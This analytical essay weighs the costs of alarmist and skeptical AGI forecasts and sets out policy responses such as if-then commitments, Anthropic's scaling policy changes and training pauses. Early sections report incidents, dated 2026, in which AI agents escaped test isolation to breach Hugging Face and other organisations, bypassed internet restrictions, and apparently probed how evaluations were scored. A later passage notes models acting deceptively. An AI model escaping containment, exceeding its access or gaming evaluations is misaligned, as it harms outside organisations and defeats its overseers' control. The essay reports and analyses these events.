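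AI companies need to stop outsiders from stealing a model's weights and stop the model itself from getting out of the systems where they test it. They can fix some weaknesses in days, but others depend on the design of chips and buildings, which is hard to change once a data centre is running.

Safety research is the hardest to schedule because nobody knows how much of it is needed. *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, a weekly news commentary, summarises a September 2026 warning from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that AI's abilities were developing rapidly, that work on controlling AI wasn't keeping pace, and that people were quickly losing the ability to monitor what models do. Extra money in the last year before AGI might achieve little, because researchers often can't design one experiment until they have the results of another.

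### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated while OpenAI tested their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR's investigation the following month found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. *AI 185 Preference Cascade* adds that OpenAI had decided not to disclose an earlier incident.

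At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

Both companies then paused some of their training. OpenAI stopped one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, as it explains in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside cyber evaluations.

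Just over three weeks after OpenAI restarted its large run, another of its agents got past restrictions on internet access during training. OpenAI then paused all other training in which its most capable models used tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press instead linked that pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites.

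These events are strong evidence that the companies' safeguards hadn't kept up with their models. In the Hugging Face case, the victim announced the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. The pauses also came after the breaches, and the August pause didn't prevent another failure in September.

But this is a poor example of skepticism causing complacency. OpenAI and Anthropic employ many people who expect AGI within a few years, and their chief executives have publicly predicted the same. The companies were unprepared anyway, probably because they were also competing to release better models. Persuading a government or a company that AGI is near may therefore not be enough to make it prepare.

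The incidents are also weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. OpenAI had set its agents to work on hacking, and one would expect models to be unusually good at that because a computer can check the results. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked. A system can do great damage that way without being able to run a legal case or design a useful experiment. Gary Marcus could accept every detail of the reports and keep his long timeline, since he has always said that AI needn't be clever to be dangerous.

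The pauses also give some idea of the downsides of caution. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August and still began rolling out Astra on 3 September. If that pause was unnecessary, it was a fairly minor mistake. The downsides of a pause lasting years would be far greater.

### Crying wolf

People most often mention lost credibility as the harm from a false alarm. If well-known researchers warn that AGI is coming by 2027 and it doesn't come, fewer people may listen when they warn again in 2032.

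In April 2022 a user posted *[RETRACTED] It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. ("Retracted" was added later, and "EA" is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) After a week of impressive papers from Google and OpenAI, the author put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%. He wanted the movement's leaders to switch to a campaign aimed at AI researchers, with the goal of limiting computing power. *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quoted the post to a much wider audience.

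The author said that crying wolf "isn't really a thing here", because AI's effects on society would be obvious within three years whether or not there had been a disaster. One commenter replied that crying wolf is always a risk. Many inventions affect society, so a prediction of big changes could come true without supporting a 30% chance of catastrophe. The author also hadn't named any events that would show he was wrong. Another commenter feared that the movement would "spend our chips" on a campaign with no plan.

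Within days the author called his post "rash and ill-conceived" and withdrew the call for an alarm, because he thought an alarm was unlikely to produce the careful, coordinated effort he wanted. He stood by his probabilities, so skeptics can't fairly count the retraction as a failed forecast. The forecast is still open, since its window of three to seven years runs from April 2025 to April 2029.

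Three years later, a commenter on the same post wrote that the author had been right and his critics wrong. The commenter remembered ChatGPT coming out a month after the retraction, but it came out nearly eight months after. ChatGPT's success showed that AI was improving quickly, but it couldn't show that a public alarm in 2022 would have led to good policy.

The more confident a forecaster was, the more trust he should lose when the predicted event doesn't happen. Suppose a reader sees a 50% chance that the forecaster has the odds right and a 50% chance that the true probability is only 2%. If he said 30% and nothing happens, her trust in him should fall from 50% to about 42%. If he said 90%, it should fall to about 9%. In practice, few people remember a probability such as 30%, but they do remember a title such as *AI 2027*, so even a careful forecaster can lose more trust than he deserves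 to.

Something like this seems to have happened in Washington in 2025. That December, *MIT Technology Review* described how policymakers had reacted to GPT-5, which many people found disappointing. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction and said events had now effectively disproved it. But GPT-5 was in line with the faster trend on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. It had fallen short of people's expectations, many of which came from OpenAI's own publicity. The administration already opposed strict rules for AI, so the disappointment may have done more to give its officials a convenient argument than to change their minds.

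### What tornado warnings can teach

Researchers have studied the effect of false alarms most directly in weather forecasting. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Its main measure was the false-alarm ratio, the share of an area's tornado warnings that no tornado followed. If false alarms teach people to ignore warnings, tornadoes should kill more people in areas with a high ratio, other things being equal.

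They found that an increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio (a typical difference between areas) raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. The national ratio fell during the period, which they estimated reduced deaths by 4% to 11%. They also found that false alarms caused about as many casualties as longer warning times prevented. The weather service therefore couldn't save lives simply by issuing more warnings and accepting more false alarms, or by issuing fewer warnings to reduce false alarms.

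Ten years later, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim et al., 2019) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. About 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but residents thought the warnings were more accurate than that. Their impressions of the false-alarm ratio did not correlate with the actual ratio in their county, and neither the actual ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether they would take shelter. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

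People who tell a researcher that they would go to the basement may not do so, which is a reason to give more weight to data on deaths than to what people say they would do. But Simmons and Sutter compared places, and a place with many false alarms may differ from others in ways their model missed. Together, the studies make a moderate effect of false alarms plausible. Even at the top of Simmons and Sutter's range, more false alarms weakened people's response without coming close to eliminating it.

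An AGI forecast is also harder to check than a tornado warning. A family in Alabama may hear several tornado warnings a year, and each is over within about an hour. A forecast of AGI by 2030 can stay open for years, and people will then argue about whether it came true. The public therefore has fewer clear false alarms to learn from, but a single well-known failed forecast could matter more because there are so few others to judge by.

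### Whether anyone still listens

If warnings about AI had used up the public's trust, the warnings of September 2026 should have had little effect. That month Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everybody. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, treats the enormous response as something that needs explaining, since so many earlier warnings had gone almost unnoticed. At least four years of alarms hadn't stopped people from paying attention to a new one. (Attention isn't the same as belief, and many people may have shared the story to mock it.)

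Warnings from the companies themselves are also easy to dismiss. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that when a company warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to go faster, critics see hypocrisy or marketing. But the company's staff work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and with early results from future models months ahead. They may be giving an honest early warning, but outsiders can't check it. Testing by outsiders would do more for the companies' credibility than better messaging.

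Some people trying to rouse the public doubt that warnings of extinction work. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) write in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such warnings haven't produced lasting public pressure. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when messages are about nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They attribute the failure of extinction warnings partly to people's reluctance to think about death and their poor grasp of exponential growth. On their account, these warnings would have worked badly even without any false alarms.

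### Marcus and Mock on the race

In his March 2026 essay, Marcus argues that the alarm has done worse than waste credibility, because people who wanted to slow AI down have instead sped it up. He was responding to Casey Mock, whose essay on a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is quoted at length in *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026).

For years, Mock writes, the AI safety community told Washington that AI was the most consequential technology in history and that whoever controlled it would control the future. Policymakers and journalists mostly accepted this, and then Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wanted the technology. Mock compares this to a child who sees a Happy Meal advertisement in every commercial break and is then driven past a McDonald's. He thinks the people who gave these warnings worried about machines disobeying and forgot to consider how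 impulsive politicians would use the ones that did as they were told.

Marcus also says that supposedly independent critics gave AI companies free publicity and helped make them rich by insisting that language models would soon change the world. He says these critics helped convince the White House that the country's survival depended on AI, and that governments then began to use unreliable systems in war, where mistakes could kill a great many people.

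Parts of this are plausible. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, from Perry World House, a foreign-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that Leopold Aschenbrenner promised in a popular essay that AGI would bring "decisive and overwhelming military advantage". It also finds that defence thinkers more widely share the fears in *AI 2027*, such as AI undermining nuclear deterrence. Anyone who believes such claims has an obvious reason to race.

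The Pentagon dispute is weaker evidence than Mock suggests. According to Oman Observer's *The future we feared is already here*, Anthropic's contract banned using Claude for mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. Pentagon officials objected that a supplier was demanding operational control over the military. Talks broke down over a clause about analysing bulk commercial data, which the government could have used to watch Americans. Officials could want such analysis from any good data-analysis tool, without having AGI in mind.

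Hegseth did more than cancel the contract. He might have reacted so strongly because he believed AI was vital to national power, or because he wanted to frighten other contractors. Marcus himself says only that the hype was "perhaps in part" responsible. Krishnan, in the same administration, had dismissed imminent AGI only a few months earlier, which also fits poorly with Marcus's argument. To support the causal claim, Marcus and Mock would need evidence such as memos or testimony in which officials gave these warnings as their reason for acting.

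The claim about money has a similar problem. Claude Code's customers are paying for a programming tool, and most would presumably buy it even if they had never heard a forecast of AGI. Investors are more likely to care about such forecasts, but they hear them directly from chief executives. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* attributes the race largely to competition. A company that stopped would lose staff to its rivals and face lawsuits from investors, and China would carry on. If that is right, most of the race would continue without help from outside critics.

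The best evidence for Marcus comes from much earlier events. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed saying this because Yudkowsky wants OpenAI shut down, but people worried about AI safety also founded Anthropic. But Yudkowsky was arguing then that AGI would be enormously important and dangerous. He didn't claim to know that it was close, so this history can't show that forecasts of *imminent* AGI started the race.

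Racing is also only partly a harm of false alarms, since a correct forecast of AGI in 2028 would give governments even more reason to race. Anyone who thinks forecasts fuel the race therefore has a reason to be careful about how they publish even accurate ones. The race can do damage even if it fails, as Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, which denies that Anthropic and OpenAI can create superintelligence at all.

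### Whether distant dangers crowd out present ones

Marcus complains that melodrama about the future distracts from cybercrime, misinformation and fake pornography. The editors of *Nature* made a similar complaint in 2023, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how the public debates risk, disputes the editorial and notes that the subject had by then reached the White House and Downing Street.

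In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint in three online experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

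Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how reading about existential threats affected these ratings. The last column gives the probability of an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference, adjusted for the many hypotheses the researchers tested. By convention, researchers look for a figure below 0.05.

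| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
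| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people take existential threats more seriously and mostly left their concern about immediate harms unchanged or slightly higher. That concern fell by 0.42 points in the second study, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance and didn't recur in the larger third study, so it may well have been chance. In every group of the third study, people still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it.

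This is good evidence against the idea that hearing about one danger makes people care less about another. But Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions straight after people had read a few headlines. They didn't measure newspaper space, research grants or legislators' time, where one subject can displace another more easily than it can in a person's concerns.

### Badly aimed laws and money

Mock cites SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, as an example of misdirected legislation, saying it put theoretical future harms ahead of present ones. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it but signed more than a dozen other AI bills around the same time, several of them about deepfakes, so in this case legislators found time to address both kinds of harm.

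The risk of bad laws is probably greatest when a warning suddenly convinces people. A commenter on the 2022 post expected governments to respond to such alarm with hasty policies meant to show they were doing everything they could. He predicted badly targeted bans and a transfer of power from researchers to government agencies that effective altruists had no control over. This is a reason to draft laws early, before a panic, even if one is skeptical of rapid AI progress.

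Money and talent are harder to trace. 80,000 Hours used to give career advice about a wide range of problems, but in 2025 it decided to concentrate on AGI. If AGI is forty years away, some of the people it advises would have done more good in global health. But some of the money for AI safety comes from donors who would never have paid for malaria nets, so that money isn't a loss to malaria prevention. Researchers would need records of what donors gave up to separate it from money that would have gone to other causes.

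### February 2020 and personal decisions

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, published an essay called "Something Big Is Happening". According to Pavón's *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, people have read it more than 70 million times. As *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* (2026) explains, Shumer compared the moment to February 2020, when a virus was spreading overseas and most people thought the concern was overblown. He argued that programmers were the first to feel AI's effects and that other professions would follow.

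The comparison shows how something that keeps doubling can look small until shortly before it is everywhere. But Pavón points out that the virus didn't depend on human institutions to spread, whereas AI has to get through markets, procurement, liability rules and the inertia of large organisations. Like Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from slow adoption, this is a good objection to predictions of sudden job losses but not to warnings about cyberattacks. The comparison also suffers from selection bias. People remember February 2020 because the pandemic came, and have mostly forgotten the outbreaks that caused similar alarm and then died out.

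Some people use the year-2000 computer bug to make the opposite point, because experts predicted chaos and hardly anything happened. But programmers had spent years fixing the bug beforehand, so it is hard to tell how much trouble their work prevented. They also knew exactly what was wrong, how to fix it and when they had to finish, whereas nobody knows any of these things about AGI.

Several critics worried about what Shumer's readers would do. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, agreed that AI could finish long, complex tasks at record speed but called the tone and other conclusions of Shumer's essay irresponsible. Weeks, in *Fact checking AI claims*, warned that believing the Covid comparison could lead people to make bad life decisions. Nobody seems to have measured how many people have left a course, changed careers or stopped saving because of a forecast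 about AI.

The cost to one person can still be large. Suppose a woman of 30 decides that money won't matter after AGI and stops putting $5,000 a year into her pension. At 40 she sees that the world is much the same and starts again. If her investments earn 5% a year after inflation, she will have about $213,000 less at 65 than if she had never stopped. Neither the person whose forecast she believed nor anyone else shares that loss with her, whereas a government that prepares for the wrong future can spread its loss over millions of taxpayers.

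## Measures that do not require agreement on timelines

Governments could avoid much of the harm from both missed warnings and false alarms by choosing measures that are worth taking whether AGI is three years away or thirty. Some people even think that finding such measures removes the need to argue about when AGI will arrive.

### Caution without imminence

In late 2025, Garrison Lovely interviewed people for *MIT Technology Review* who were still worried about AI. One of them, according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, was the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says the case for caution doesn't depend on AGI being imminent. Russell compares AI to an asteroid that will hit the Earth decades from now. Nobody would wait until the year before impact to start work on deflecting it, because nobody knows how long that would take. Similarly, nobody knows how long it will take to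 learn to control an AI more capable than people.

Comparing AGI to a distant asteroid gives a good reason to start early, but astronomers can learn a lot about a distant asteroid, while nobody knows how AGI will be built. Researchers who had spent the 1980s learning to control the rule-based AI of the time would have learned little that applied to language models. Early work that doesn't depend on how AGI is designed, such as training inspectors, is the most valuable.

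Gary Marcus reaches a similar conclusion, although he expects AGI much later. He wants society to work much harder on AI safety because even 10 or 20 years is "not a lot". The EU's AI Act supports his view, since its first duties for high-risk systems will apply more than six years after it was proposed. Ten years would leave time for one such law and perhaps one round of corrections.

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argued in 2025 that a plan that has to change whenever somebody moves a forecast by a year is too fragile to be worth pursuing. She has seen people drop projects that would have done the most good around 2029 and spend months looking for quicker ones, which turned out worse. They acted as if work unfinished by the median date for AGI would be worthless, when by definition there is a 50% chance that AGI comes later. One reader agreed about medians but thought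 people should plan around the whole range of dates. The reader also said that forecasts had persuaded people in government to take AGI seriously, whereas Elmore thinks they mostly cause panic and quibbling.

Elmore proposes pausing development of the most advanced models indefinitely, until it is safe to continue. She says this is right at almost any level of AI. But she also says that the danger has been too great and too near for at least two years, and "too near" is a claim about timelines. For someone who expects AGI in 2060, a pause now would mean giving up decades of benefits from better models. The claim that timelines don't matter is much easier to defend for measures that sacrifice less.

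### Defences that help either way

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor mainly propose resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, a language model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it will be used for marketing or phishing. They would therefore rely less on the model refusing and more on later defences, such as filters on incoming email. These filters also work against criminals who write their own emails or use a model without safeguards.

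A hospital that patches its software and tests its backups will suffer less from ordinary ransomware even if AI never improves again, and it will also be better protected if AI improves quickly. Under the threshold rule, a measure whose benefits exceed its cost without rapid progress has a negative K, so it is worth taking however unlikely rapid progress is.

Resilience may still provide far too little protection. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can control advanced AI without solving alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as people intend. It also objects to their willingness to give speculative risks lower priority. Resilience works best when society survives the first attacks and learns from them, and backups would be little help against an AI that could defeat every defender at once. Both sides can therefore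 support improving a hospital's security and still disagree about whether such measures are nearly enough.

### Agreeing on a trigger in advance

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023. In an if-then commitment, a company or government decides in advance what it will do if an AI turns out to have a particular ability. If the safeguards aren't ready in time, the company delays releasing or developing the model.

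Karnofsky gives an example of an if-then commitment in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The trigger is an AI that could guide a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. He suggests a threshold of a success rate above 10% for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A company whose model passed this threshold could release it only in a form that reliably kept even a determined person from getting such advice. The company would also have to store the model's weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. If it couldn't do both, it shouldn't even keep the model.

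People who expect this ability soon can support the commitment because they expect it to bring in safeguards soon, and people who think the ability is decades away can support the commitment because they expect to pay for little more than testing.

As an invented example of the compromise, suppose the safeguards cost $200 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm if models gain the ability within five years. A skeptic puts the chance of this at 5%, and a believer puts it at 60%. If the company must decide now, the skeptic expects building the safeguards to lose $150 million on average, and the believer expects it to gain $400 million. Now suppose a perfect test costs $5 million, and the company builds the safeguards only if a model fails it. The skeptic then expects a gain of $35 million and the believer a gain of $475 million, so both should agree to test first.

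But if the test also gives a false alarm in half the cases where the ability is absent, the skeptic expects to lose $60 million and should withdraw her support. She can accept a false-alarm rate of up to about 18%. The compromise therefore depends on accurate tests. It also depends on the company having time to build the safeguards after the alarm.

Karnofsky knew that accurate tests would be hard to design. The ideal experiment would give novices an AI and see whether they could make a weapon, but nobody can run it safely. Researchers could run a similar experiment with a harmless substitute, but that is slow and expensive. Most companies therefore relied on quick tests, such as questions about biology, that were much easier than helping to make a weapon. A model that does badly on these tests is probably harmless, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous.

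### Buying evidence

Transparency and outside evaluation are meant to help governments and the public learn sooner what is happening. Companies publish what their models can do and what went wrong, and let independent evaluators check. This gives skeptics a public record if progress is slow and governments earlier notice if it is fast. For example, METR's report on Anthropic changed many forecasts, even though it was heavily redacted.

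Each of the three approaches addresses part of the International AI Safety Report's "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. A government can improve resilience without knowing how fast AI will progress. An if-then commitment lets it postpone expensive measures without reopening the debate when the evidence arrives. Transparency can shorten the wait for evidence, but it protects people only if someone acts on the information.

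All three measures can fail if AI improves faster than researchers can study it. This had already begun to happen in assessing the risk from biological weapons. According to Anthropic (2026), its models began to pass most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but passing didn't show that they were dangerous either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

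### What became of Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic explained this problem in February 2026, when it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, an if-then commitment first adopted in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had promised under the old policy to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

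Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has had some of its intended effects. Anthropic says it built better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons because of the policy, and in May 2025 it introduced stricter safeguards although it wasn't certain that its models required them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's release. California, New York and the EU later began requiring developers of the most advanced models to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks.

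But Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. The ambiguous results were a weak argument for action, and the American government had become more interested in competitiveness. No single company could implement some of the safeguards planned for later levels. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

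Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if one careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, though it acknowledges that this had not yet happened. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model can show that it has strong safeguards and Anthropic needs time to match them. The policy doesn't require a delay if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, even though that is probably the most dangerous kind of race.

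Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word. In a forum discussion titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one person said Anthropic's employees had told him in almost every conversation to hold the company to the policy as an explicit commitment. Karnofsky's 2024 paper had allowed for "escape clauses" in case a less careful rival came close to building a better model. Such a clause stops careful companies from falling behind, but it also weakens the promise most when competitors are close.

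Another weakness of the old design was that the company itself decided whether its models had crossed a threshold that would force it to do something expensive. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research. It added that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would have liked.

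The new threshold is a model that could help achieve in one year the AI progress that would take two at the 2018–2024 pace. In April Anthropic had to clarify that this meant progress in AI's abilities, not researchers' productivity. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, but it used a baseline that began in March 2024 rather than the 2018–2024 pace. People can therefore disagree about whether a company has reached its own threshold even when they have a good estimate.

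*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* raises another objection by considering what people would have written in 2020. They might have promised to pause if an AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its makers' goals. Models have now done such things or come close, and the companies did not pause. Those may have been poor triggers, since a model can deceive someone in a test without being able to do much harm. But people could call any trigger poor once a model reaches it, so someone other than the company should decide whether it counts.

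### Pauses without a trigger

The pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer and early autumn of 2026 came after Anthropic had dropped its pledge, and mostly followed accidents. Anthropic paused again on 30 November, halting the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and postponing early training of its next model from November to January. Dario Amodei said that no incident had caused this six-week delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that he promised to extend it if security hadn't improved enough by January, but that smaller research projects were continuing and would make up some of the lost time.

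In February an Anthropic executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. By November the company alone was delaying its next model, at considerable cost and less than two weeks after its shares began trading. A company can evidently pause without having promised to. But nobody could have predicted this delay from a published test, so it lacks what made if-then commitments attractive to both sides. Believers in rapid progress had no assurance that the company would slow down, and skeptics couldn't check its reason for doing so.

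Anthropic now relies more on public goals that it grades itself. On 6 October it met one nearly three months early by building an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The system had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in Anthropic's reward programme combined, which is a demanding and fairly clear standard. A goal it met in April only required it to launch some security research projects.

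OpenAI proposed a return to thresholds on the same day that Anthropic announced its delay. Companies would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one, according to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts text. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* says the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, and that common standards would keep careful companies from being at a disadvantage.

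Perplexity is a single number, so it would be harder to argue about than Anthropic's thresholds. But it measures how well a model predicts text, and reinforcement learning, longer thinking and better tools can all make a model more capable at dangerous tasks without improving that much. OpenAI therefore also needs the other evaluations it proposes, which may have the same ambiguities that Anthropic encountered.

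### What the two camps accept

In July 2025 a workshop in Washington brought together people from both sides of the timelines dispute. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and failed to find any. This led to a joint statement by the writers of *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the magazine Asterisk published that November. These are its main points about policy:

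| What both camps accept | Where they still differ |
|---|---|
| Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI as possibly misaligned and fund research on the problem | Narayanan and Kapoor expect other controls to help manage AI's effects, while the *AI 2027* writers expect those controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman |
| Today's AI shouldn't have autonomous control of critical systems | The *AI 2027* writers might eventually hand over important decisions, once there is rigorous proof of safety |
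| Companies should disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test models during and after training | None stated |
| The law should protect whistleblowers and independent safety researchers | None stated |
| Governments need their own technical experts to follow AI's abilities and its spread | None stated |
| It is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, though not as fast as possible | None stated |
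| A rapid, secret jump in AI's abilities would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one | The *AI 2027* writers expect self-improving AI to cause rapid gains, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect a lack of real-world data and other bottlenecks to prevent them |

Most of these measures provide information or limit what people entrust to AI. They are cheap compared with a long pause and would be useful even if AGI never arrived. The agreement is fairly general, though, and doesn't cover, for example, who would pay the auditors or what should happen to a model that fails an audit.

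The writers also agreed on several predictions. They thought AI might match or beat the best humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly including ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra's high scores on that test in 2026 are therefore poor evidence for choosing between the two views.

They also agreed that "strong AGI", AI that can do virtually everything at least as well as the best humans, would probably not arrive before 2029. The *AI 2027* writers accepted this "only barely", as their median forecasts were 2030, 2033 and 2035. They have since moved their forecasts much earlier, so at least some of them may no longer accept it. This doesn't undermine the policy list, because both sides chose measures they thought sensible in either future.

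### Where the dates matter again

In November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Three of these, risk assessments, mandatory testing and outside evaluators working inside the companies, are close to what the two camps had accepted a year earlier. The other two, speed limits on AI that improves itself and a slower pace for the most advanced models, go beyond the joint statement. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) that Anthropic planned to produce a more detailed policy on the pace of development by mid-January 2027.

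Amodei rejects a complete stop, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants to slow down now because he thinks this is the most dangerous period in AI's development, which is a judgement about timing. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that even the best practices Anthropic aims for would be adequate.

The best time for a company or country to pause depends heavily on when AGI will arrive, because it can give up its lead only once. Suppose a careful company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If AGI is a year away, the company could spend those six months on safety without falling behind. If AGI is fifteen years away, a six-month pause now would delay useful products and probably make little difference to how AGI turns out.

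Some ways of slowing AI development depend less on predicting when rapid progress will come. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models. If each generation of models takes six months, this adds about 8% to the time. If AI speeds up research so much that a generation takes two weeks, the wait doubles the time. A fixed delay therefore slows development proportionally more as progress speeds up. A skeptic about rapid progress has little reason to object to such a rule, because she expects it to have almost no effect. Two weeks may, however, be too short to find a well-hidden fault.

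Restricting open models, whose weights anyone can download, is harder to agree on. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Karnofsky saw a case for banning the open release of any model that crosses the weapons tripwire. He also thought some risks might justify tighter security at companies but not a ban, because open models have large benefits. Any ability becomes cheaper to reproduce over time, so a ban mostly delays its spread. People who expect an extremely dangerous model in 2027 may highly value two extra years to build defences, while those who expect it in 2045 will see little point in restricting today's models and will doubt that governments can enforce a ban for decades.

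Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that keeping powerful AI in a few hands would make society less resilient, because a fault in one company's model could affect everybody who relied on it. They think drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Inspectors could watch three companies more easily than three hundred, but those companies, or the government that controlled them, would have enormous power. People who expect AGI within two years might accept this concentration of power as a temporary emergency measure. If AGI hadn't arrived by then, whoever held that power could always justify keeping it by saying that AGI was about to arrive.
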